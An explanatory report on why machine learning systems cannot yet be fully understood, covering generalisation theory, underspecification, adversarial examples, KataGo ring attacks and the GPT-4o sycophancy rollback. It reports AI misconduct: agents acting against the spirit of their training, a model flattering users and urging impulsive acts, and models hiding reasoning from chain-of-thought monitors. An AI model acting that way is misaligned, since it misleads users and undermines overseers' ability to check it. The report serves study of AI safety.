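# Whether current machine learning systems can be fully understood and trusted given unknown failure modes

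## What do understanding, trust and assurance mean for a machine learning system?

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a mathematical function step by step until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. The method underlies driverless cars, programs that read medical scans, and large language models, which write text and computer code on request. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the function, but not the rules that the finished system follows, and nobody can yet state those rules in full.

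Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how far to trust a machine learning system that nobody fully understands. Some argue that such a system may fail in ways nobody has thought to look for, so people should limit its use. Others reply that people have always relied on things they only partly understood, such as medicines, and that enough testing can provide confidence without full understanding. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups often use "understand" and "trust" in different senses.

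### How training works

Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. In a network that labels photographs, the input is the brightness of each pixel and the output is a score for each possible label.

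Training starts from random parameters, so the early answers are worthless. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the network's answer and the right answer into a single number, which is higher the worse the answer is. The training program then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. If *w* stands for the whole list of parameters, *L* for the loss and *η* for the size of the step, one round of adjustment is

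*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∇*L*(*w*(old))

where ∇*L*, the gradient, is the list of those slopes.

A model with one parameter is enough to show the whole training process. Suppose the model's output is *w* times its input, and its only training example has the input 2 and the right answer 6. The loss is the square of the error. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope of the loss is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step brings *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After enough steps, *w* settles near 3, where the loss is zero, without anyone having entered that value.

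Developers train large models by repeating the same step on a vast scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage called pre-training, in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on narrower data, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they do not. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, describes AI as, to a first approximation, the product of repeating a straightforward optimisation step many times on an enormous amount of computing power.

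In the one-parameter model, anyone can see that the 3 is the ratio of answer to input. This transparency disappears in a large network, where a single parameter typically helps process many unrelated inputs and training favours any setting that lowers the loss, whether or not a person could understand it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A food delivery app lets a customer leave a tip because a programmer wrote that feature. When a language model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei writes that anyone who looks inside the model finds "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

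The builders of a neural network can print out every parameter and repeat every multiplication behind an answer, and still not know why the network gave it. A complete record of the arithmetic may not explain the answer, just as a ledger of every purchase in a country would not by itself explain a recession.

### Four kinds of understanding

People mean several things when they say they understand a network, and an invented example helps to separate them. Suppose a team trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels. Nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, and training happens to produce parameters that respond mainly to the ground. The classifier is right on 98% of new photographs from the same collection.

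The team knows the training procedure thoroughly. Its members wrote the code, kept every photograph and could repeat the training, but they still do not know that the model relies on the grass. Developers of large models are in much the same position. They choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Amodei compares these choices to a gardener's choice of species, water and trellis, which determines roughly where a plant grows but not its exact shape.

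Someone can predict a system's behaviour without understanding how it works. A farmer who has used the classifier for a month, and has never heard of a parameter, might notice that it calls everything on a green field a cow. The farmer could then predict its answers better than the team can. But those predictions are based on what the farmer has observed, so they may fail as soon as the farmer photographs something unlike anything from that month, such as a cow in snow.

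A third person might explain a single output by its internal causes. This researcher downloads the finished classifier, knowing nothing about how the team trained it, and studies one photograph that it labels "cow". Some units respond strongly to green texture and raise the "cow" score, and when the researcher switches them off, the label changes. This explains what caused one answer, but the classifier may reach the same label by another route for the next photograph. Anthropic's researchers have done similar work on a language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal pattern for "Dallas", which triggered one for "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin". Amodei reported in April 2025 that they had found only a small number of such pathways by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

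The most demanding kind of understanding is a theory of generalisation, which would let someone predict how a trained model will behave in new conditions, on inputs that were not in its training data. For the classifier, the theory might show that networks trained on photographs with this much overlap between animal and background will mislabel about four in ten cows on sand. A theorist could derive that figure from a description of the photographs without seeing the team's code or examining the finished network, and would not need to know which cows would be mislabelled. No such theory exists for large models. Pachocki calls the present state unsatisfactory, doubts that researchers can fix it soon without help from more powerful AI, and treats OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

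Distinguishing these senses of understanding shows that some familiar claims are compatible. The claim that a network is "only matrix multiplication" and that engineers understand it perfectly well is right about the procedure, while the claim that nobody understands it is right about the theory. For safety, users need to be able to predict how the system will behave across the conditions of actual use. Observation can support those predictions for conditions like those already seen. Beyond them, only a theory, or an explanation that holds for more than one case, gives a reason to expect observed patterns to continue.

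### Known, unmeasured and unidentified failures

A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong, such as reliably producing a harmful output for a certain type of input. The people responsible for a system know more about some of its failure modes than others.

Suppose the classifier's team hears about cows on sand, collects 500 photographs of them and finds that the classifier mislabels 190, or 38%. This failure is known and measured, so the team can decide whether a given use can tolerate it. The team also suspects that the classifier mislabels photographs taken at dusk, but it has none to test with. That failure is known but not measured, and the team could measure it with enough time and money. Now suppose that many of the camel pictures carry one photo agency's faint logo in the corner, and that the classifier labels anything with the logo "camel". If nobody on the team has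 noticed, this is an unknown failure mode, one that nobody responsible for the system has identified, so no test was aimed at it.

An unknown failure mode can affect test results. If a random test set includes a few cows with the logo, they raise the overall error rate slightly, and the team counts the errors without noticing that they share a cause. "Unknown" here means unknown to the people responsible for the system. A rival, a customer or an attacker may know about the logo and exploit it.

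Whether a failure counts as known also depends on how specifically it is described. Developers of language models know that users can "jailbreak" a model, which means getting around its refusals with a cleverly phrased request. Amodei points out that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks and that the only way to find a particular one is by trial. A developer who lists "jailbreaks" as a risk therefore knows the category but not most of the specific requests that would work.

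Unidentified failures can become measured ones as people learn about a system. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited use by its own staff exposed failures in a new model that existing tests had not captured. The company then built tests for them, so those failures are now measured. Nobody can directly count the failures that remain unidentified. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the problem to a lack of guarantees. Control theory and related fields let engineers validate aircraft and cars as having an extremely low chance of failure, while many machine learning systems go into use with a risk of meeting "a previously unknown scenario" that makes them fail.

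### Reliance, trust and assurance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, as people do with chairs, lifts and weather forecasts. Many philosophers use "trust" in a stronger sense, which also involves crediting the other party with good aims or commitments. The distinction goes back to Annette Baier, who wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A friend can betray someone by breaking a promise, but a chair that collapses only disappoints its owner. Philosophers still dispute what distinguishes trust from reliance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust explains.

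It follows from Baier's view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who monitor and constrain someone, and so never let that person prove trustworthy, may rely on that person but do not trust them. AI companies increasingly run their most capable models under constant monitoring, with the means to stop them. By this standard, the companies are arranging to rely on their models without having to trust them, which seems sensible when nobody can check a model's aims directly.

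Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. (Some use the word more narrowly. CSET, for example, uses it for whether human operators can easily analyse and understand a system.) A person can rely on a system out of habit, or trust it because it is polite, without any assurance. Others must be able to examine the evidence because a developer's private conviction gives nobody else a reason for confidence. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;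 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assurance that such a programme can give the public depends on how much the assessors may see and publish.

No complex technology is fully understood or fully trusted. Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Aircraft engineers aim for an extremely low chance of failure, not zero. These comparisons are only partly reassuring, since Amodei also calls the present ignorance about AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". But because no complex technology meets the ideal, falling short of it cannot settle whether to use a system. That decision depends on how much confidence a person can have in the system, for which use, and on what evidence. The cow classifier that relies on grass may be good enough to sort holiday pictures,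 but it should not decide whether a driverless car brakes for an animal on a desert road.

### What counts as "before release"

A company can test most software freely before release, meaning before customers get it, because a program on the company's own premises harms few people. That assumption no longer holds for the most capable AI models, and "before release" now covers several separate decisions for them.

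The earliest need for assurance comes during training. Developers now train models by letting them carry out long tasks on computers, so a model can do damage before anyone outside the research team has used it. An April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached its highest risk threshold, regardless of deployment plans. By August 2026, the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. The following month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier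 reinforcement learning run.

In internal deployment, which follows training, a developer's own staff or systems use the model for real work, and the model has access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before staff may use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

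External deployment also takes two forms, limited and general release. In a limited release, a developer gives the model to selected customers or testers, watches what happens and can withdraw it. A general release opens the model to anyone, which increases the variety of uses. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still switch it off after release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download.

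Companies' safety policies have moved in the same direction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of evaluations as a feature these policies share, with tests during training, before deployment and after it. Each stage needs its own evidence because the people exposed to the model and the things it can access are different. Outsiders have the least evidence about the earliest stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of how developers build, test and safeguard advanced models is limited, particularly for systems that companies use only internally.

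## Why does incomplete understanding of deep learning leave risks unknown?

The case for expecting unknown failure modes has to be indirect, because naming one makes it known. It rests on the limits of what researchers know about deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers, and it has four steps:

1. A model's behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested depends on how the model generalises from its training data.
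2. No present theory predicts generalisation in enough detail to tell developers what a particular model will do in a particular new situation.
3. Tests cover only a small part of the conditions that a widely used model meets.
4. Therefore, some failure modes may exist that nobody has identified.

Developers cannot test a language model on every request it might receive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ twenty-word strings, and although most are nonsense, the sensible ones are still far too many to try. Testing a small selection would be enough if the model treated similar requests similarly, but whether it does, and which requests count as similar, depends on how it generalises. Developers can estimate the overall failure rate without understanding how the model generalises by testing a random sample of real requests, but the estimate holds only for that mix of requests.

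### Pachocki's and Amodei's versions

Pachocki describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and he regards generalisation as its fundamental challenge. As models become more capable, people use them in settings less and less like those they were trained in. The values that developers reinforced in training may not carry over to these settings, and developers may not be able to tell in advance whether they will.

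Pachocki sees this weakness in both of the main ways of training a model to behave well. One has a judge, usually another AI, score the model's actions against a written specification. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on the range of situations covered in training. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. The other method builds on good conduct the model learned from pre-training text. Enough later training on very hard goals can undo this conduct, because the model can learn to distort well-meaning reasoning to favour whatever achieves the goal.

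Since no theory guarantees that either method works, Pachocki thinks that being able to check a model's alignment by observing it is arguably even more important than the methods. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The company tries not to reward or penalise this text, so that training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide anything in it. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on the technique less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

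Amodei argues that because AI models are opaque, developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that they did not intend, and struggle to rule it out. The same opacity, he adds, makes it hard to find evidence that the danger is real. When he wrote in April 2025, the case that training might produce deceptive or power-seeking models rested largely on theoretical arguments, which some people found thoroughly compelling and others "laughably unconvincing". He could sympathise with both reactions. In his view, nobody knows whether the risk is high, and this ignorance is unacceptable for systems that will be central to the economy and national security.

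Both men have first-hand knowledge of these systems and a commercial interest in how people see them. The claim that theory falls short does not depend on their word, because researchers have been documenting the gap for a decade.

### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by limits on a model's capacity, meaning how flexibly it can fit different data. If a straight line passes close to all of a thousand points on a graph, it has probably captured a real pattern, because a straight line cannot fit most sets of points that well. A curve flexible enough to pass through any thousand points would have fitted these whether or not there was a pattern.

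Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the central result. Let *H* be the set of functions that training can choose from. For a function *h* in that set, let *L*(train) be its error rate on the training examples and *L*(new) its error rate on new examples from the same source. If *H* has limited capacity and there are enough training examples, then

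Probability( |*L*(new) − *L*(train)| ≤ ε for every *h* in *H* ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε and δ can be as small as anyone likes, although smaller values require more examples. A low error rate in training is then good evidence of a low error rate on new examples.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this could explain the success of neural networks. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs, and gave every training photograph a random label. There was now nothing to learn about what a ship looks like. They then trained the same networks as before, with the same settings. One of them, a version of a network called Inception with about 1.6 million parameters, gave these results:

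| Training labels | Measures against overfitting | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | On | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | Off | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | Off | 100% | 9.78% |

The network fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

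A network that can fit any labelling has such high capacity that the theorem's guarantee becomes empty. Capacity also cannot explain why the same network generalised well after one training run and not at all after another. Stability, another classical idea, measures how much the result of training changes when a single example is replaced. Its standard form does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues also could not attribute the good generalisation to regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), because the network still classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly without the two measures they switched off.

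Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems remain true, but their conditions do not hold for these networks. Researchers were left with systems that worked but no accepted explanation of why.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which happens because the model starts fitting chance patterns in the training examples. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error peaks at around the size where the model can just fit every training example, then falls as the model grows further, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A common explanation is that a model at the peak has few ways to fit the data, so fitting every error in the data distorts it. A larger model has many ways to fit the data, and training tends to find a smooth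 one.

Researchers disagree about how much of deep learning remains mysterious. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand about 95% of double descent, but leaves open when fitting noisy data perfectly does harm. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces double descent in simple linear models and argues that it never required a new view of generalisation, while accepting that deep learning is mysterious in other ways. Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied with the usual explanation, which is that training favours simple functions and simple functions generalise. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to its performance on new data, since the classical theorems concern the simplicity of the whole set of available functions. Whether a function counts as simple also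 depends on the language used to describe it.

For the safety argument it matters less who is right, because this debate is about new examples from the same source as the training data. A complete answer would explain why the cow classifier gets 98% of new photographs from its own collection right. It would not reveal what the classifier does with a cow on sand. The error rate in actual use has three parts:

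error in use = error on training examples
+ (error on new examples from the same source − error on training examples)
+ (error in use − error on new examples from the same source)

Classical theory and most of the work on double descent deal with the middle part. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, explains that nobody can bound the last part without assumptions about how the deployment distribution differs from the training data. For instance, one might assume that the causes of a disease are the same in every hospital and only the scanners differ, but the bound fails if that assumption is wrong.

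### Equal scores, different models

Underspecification adds to the difficulty because developers can't be sure which of several equally well-fitting models training has produced. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which the unknowns are the rate at which infected people pass on the disease (β) and the number of days they stay infectious (*D*). Early case counts can be used to estimate only the growth rate, β − 1/*D*. A growth rate of 0.3 a day could come from β = 1.3 and *D* = 1, or from β = 0.4 and *D* = 10. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, but at the peak about 3% of the population is infected in the first and about 40% in the second. Which version a training run produces depends on arbitrary details, such as its starting values.

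D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in deep learning. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

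The team found the same thing in language when it trained 100 versions of a system built on BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they relied to different degrees on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

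Some of the effects were small. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Any two copies still disagreed on about half of the photographs, compared with a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of that disagreement reflects how often they were wrong. Ten versions of a program that detects eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, but there were only 287 such images. For a skin-condition classifier, chance could explain most of the variation between skin types.

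Even so, the experiments show that developers can hold the data, code and test score fixed and still not know which of several differently behaving models they have. D'Amour and colleagues found the differences because they thought to test the models on pixelated images and images from a new camera. They would have missed any differences that appear only under conditions they didn't think to test.

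Better training methods may not be enough to solve this. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) examines whether classifiers that recognise water birds by the water behind them have a flawed learning method or are making the best inference the photographs support. If even an ideal learner would rely on the water, improving the algorithm would not help. Someone would have to notice that the photographs lack the necessary information and then supply it.

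### What scaling laws predict

Deep learning does have some impressively accurate predictions. A language model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. As developers add computing power, data and parameters, the average loss on new text falls along a smooth curve, roughly

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *C* is the amount of computing power, *E* is a floor that the loss approaches, and *A* and α are numbers that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.05, ten times the computing power would reduce the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%. Regularities of this kind are called scaling laws. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds a similar regularity between a model's loss on one collection of text and its loss on another, so some of this predictability extends to unfamiliar text.

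Scaling laws do not reliably predict particular abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on individual tasks closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes some tasks on which models improve steadily with scale, others on which they level off and a few on which they get worse. The paper's remedy, a second neural network trained to make the forecasts, beat a standard method by 44% on average across 66 tasks, but it does not explain the behaviour.

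A model's average loss can hide almost any rare behaviour. If a model goes badly wrong on one word in 100,000, and its loss on each of those words is 5 higher, the average rises by only 0.00005. Nobody would notice that on a scaling curve, even though those words might be instructions for making a poison. More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss does correspond to capability across models of different sizes and designs, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. But this finding covers only tasks that researchers have already chosen to measure, which do not include unidentified failure modes.

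### What theory has added since 2025

In the most optimistic recent survey, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see the beginnings of a "learning mechanics" that would describe training as mechanics describes moving bodies. Some of it is already useful. Engineers can find a good step size on a small network and transfer it to a large one, because theorists have worked out how step size should change with network size.

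Most of the safety argument would still apply even with the theory that Simon and colleagues describe, which deals mainly with coarse statistics and average cases. They expect that extending it to large language models will take considerable time, and they list predicting the exponents in scaling laws from first principles as an unsolved problem. They also think that a good theory should leave out detail. The theory of gases predicts the pressure in a tank without giving the position of any one molecule, and a rare failure in a language model may be the kind of detail that a theory of deep learning would also leave out. Still, safety is one of their reasons for wanting the theory, and they hope that it will give research on models' internals a firmer basis.

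In October 2026, Hunter, Terry and colleagues tested how well anyone can predict the side effects of training, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They took 24 traits, such as cooperativeness, spitefulness and power-seeking, and pushed language models towards one trait at a time, in the main comparison by training each model on 50 examples of the trait. They then measured how the other 23 traits changed and correlated the results with forecasts from several methods. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method had ranked all the side effects correctly, and 0 would mean that its forecasts had no value.

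The best method, which scored 0.71, was to run the same training on other models and assume that the results would carry over. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model that read descriptions of the experiment but saw no results, scored about 0.35. Forecasts based on how traits correlate in people scored 0.32. One unwelcome side effect was that training for cooperativeness made all three models in the study more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest.

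The study is limited because each combination was run only once, two of the three models were small, and another language model scored the answers. Still, its results suggest that generalisation is partly predictable, and that at present predicting it requires running an experiment. Developers can do that for any trait they think to measure.

### From ignorance to risk

The four-step argument ends with "may" and cannot support a stronger conclusion. Suppose one system is known to fail once in 10,000 uses. Another is equally likely to be flawless or to fail once in 5,000 uses, and nobody knows which. The chance that the next use fails is 1 in 10,000 for both. Over a million uses, the first system should fail about 100 times and the second either never or about 200 times, which also averages 100. Not knowing the second system's failure rate widens the range of possible outcomes without raising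 the average. A developer could accept every step of the argument and still reasonably release the system.

Sceptics can also point to history. Simon and colleagues note that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that people developed aeroplanes largely by trial and error before a good theory of flight existed. The machines helped to produce the theory in both cases. If people had waited for a theory, they would have gone without the machines and perhaps the theory too. This reply is strong because it rests on a long record of success.

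The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026; roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us") argues against Pachocki that a system nobody can explain is not thereby out of control, because people choose its loss, data and training method and can switch the training off. It also unfairly accuses Pachocki of treating a gap in present knowledge as proof that AI is unknowable in principle; he doubts only that a theory will come soon. The off switch is a safeguard, but only against failures that someone notices in time. Choosing the data and method gives less control than it seems to, since D'Amour and colleagues kept both fixed and still got models that behaved differently. Huxiu has a stronger objection to Pachocki's proposed remedy, an automated AI researcher, which would use one poorly understood system to make sense of others.

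To answer the sceptics, defenders of the argument have to explain how AI differs from a steam engine. One difference is the scale of use. A failure that occurs once in ten million requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100,000 tests, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about 100 times daily. Early aircraft were few, so their faults appeared while few people were exposed, whereas a new AI model can reach millions of people within days.

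Scale matters most when individual failures are severe. If the worst a model can do is summarise a hotel review badly, a hundred bad summaries a day are a nuisance, and the developer can fix the fault when people complain. Pachocki and Amodei are writing about models that act on their own and have access to important systems. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, which would let them affect much of the world without a physical body. A single failure by such a model could do irreversible harm, and fixing the fault afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

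Failures may also be correlated, so that many systems fail together. If a thousand hospitals each used a different diagnostic program, and each program failed independently on one day in a thousand, then on an average day one hospital would have to send its patients elsewhere. If all thousand hospitals used copies of the same model, an unusual input, such as a new scan format, might make every copy fail on the same day. If this happened one day in a thousand, the average would still be one failure a day, but every hospital would fail at once and there would be nowhere to send the patients.

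Buying models from several suppliers may give less protection than it seems. Simon and colleagues review evidence that separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as models get larger and better. The apparent strength of this effect depends on how researchers measure it, and the copies of ResNet-50 show that even identically trained networks can diverge under unusual conditions. A mixture of models therefore probably gives some protection against faults that all copies of a single model would share.

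These differences explain why a wide range of possible outcomes can be worse than a narrow one with the same average. If 200 failures at once do more than twice the harm of 100, the uncertain system in the earlier comparison is more dangerous. But scale, severity and correlation affect only how much harm a hidden failure would do; they are not evidence that one exists. The best evidence on whether hidden failures exist is the record of systems that passed their tests and then failed in use.

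## Which failures did testing miss, and why?

Some of the best-documented failures reached the public, which proves that the developers' checks let them through. Researchers found others only by looking for them, and ordinary users might never have encountered those weaknesses. Earlier tests missed these failures for four main reasons: nobody sampled the conditions that cause the failure, nobody measured the property that went wrong, the developer tested the parts but not the whole system, or someone saw a warning and discounted it.

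### Conditions nobody sampled

Developers usually test an image classifier on photographs that were not in its training data. Networks were already doing well on such tests when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported a weakness in them. By changing the pixels of a correctly classified image so slightly that a person could barely see the difference, the researchers could make a network give it a wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples. To make one, they started with an image *x*, picked a wrong label *l* and searched for the smallest change *r* for which

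*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

where *f* stands for the network's choice of label. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

Ordinary testing would hardly ever find these images by chance. One network in the study, trained on handwritten digits, mislabelled only 1.64% of its test images. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and changes averaging 0.058 made the network mislabel every image the researchers altered, yet random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

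Suppose a simplified network adds up 784 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.06 in whichever direction lowers the total. The total falls by 784 × 0.06, or about 47. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only √784 × 0.06, or about 1.7. An attacker can find the harmful directions by calculating how the network's output changes with each pixel, much as the training program calculates its own adjustments. A tester who adds random noise has almost no chance of finding them.

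More than a decade later, researchers still disagree about the cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label, and that classifiers learn these like any other useful pattern. The team altered images so that a standard classifier gave them wrong labels, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The whole collection looked mislabelled to people, but the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible patterns must carry real information.

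Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute adversarial examples to networks packing many features into too few units, which makes the features interfere with each other. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a third, geometric explanation. They examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For small photographs described by 3,072 numbers, this set varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of the class varied in only 10 to 20. The set therefore nearly fills the space of possible images, so a photograph of a dog is always close to an image the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were harder to fool, as the explanation predicts.

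The main defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data, and it has helped considerably. An undefended network that Salvatore and colleagues tested got 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR10 photographs right, but none when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 defended classifiers, and the most robust one on CIFAR10 scored 75.28% under attacks of that size. It scored 93.6% on ordinary photographs, about six points below the best undefended classifier. The 75.28% is an upper limit, because someone may yet devise a stronger attack, and it covers only small changes to the pixels.

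Defended classifiers can still differ from people in other ways. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. Two classifiers that always give opposite answers to a two-way question must average 50%, so this result shows only that none of the four was closer to human judgement than the classifiers it disagreed with. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that were not involved in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

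Testing also missed a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a second program trained to play against KataGo, that won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Such weaknesses might seem less likely in Go, because the rules limit what an opponent can do and programs have played far better than any human for years. KataGo had also learned by playing against itself, which should penalize any weakness that its opponent can find, and professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019.

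The adversary lost even to amateur Go players, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. As far as the team knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

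KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then stopped winning, but newly trained ones still beat KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues also tried nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo to beat it (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

| Defence | Search steps KataGo took per move | Games the new adversary won |
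|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training from ring positions, up to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of the same training, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because more search makes KataGo harder to beat, but KataGo played at a superhuman level in all of them. The adversary in the last row was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. Tseng and colleagues then built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it also lost to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistakes.

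The failure rate of both image classifiers and Go programs depends on who chooses the inputs. These failures were so rare in ordinary use that years of play did not reveal the ring weakness in Go programs, but an opponent who searched for them could cause them most of the time. Knowing about a weakness has also not been enough to remove it.

### Properties nobody measured

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

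OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the update was released. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert staff who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

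No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, and the company's written rules for the model's behaviour explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

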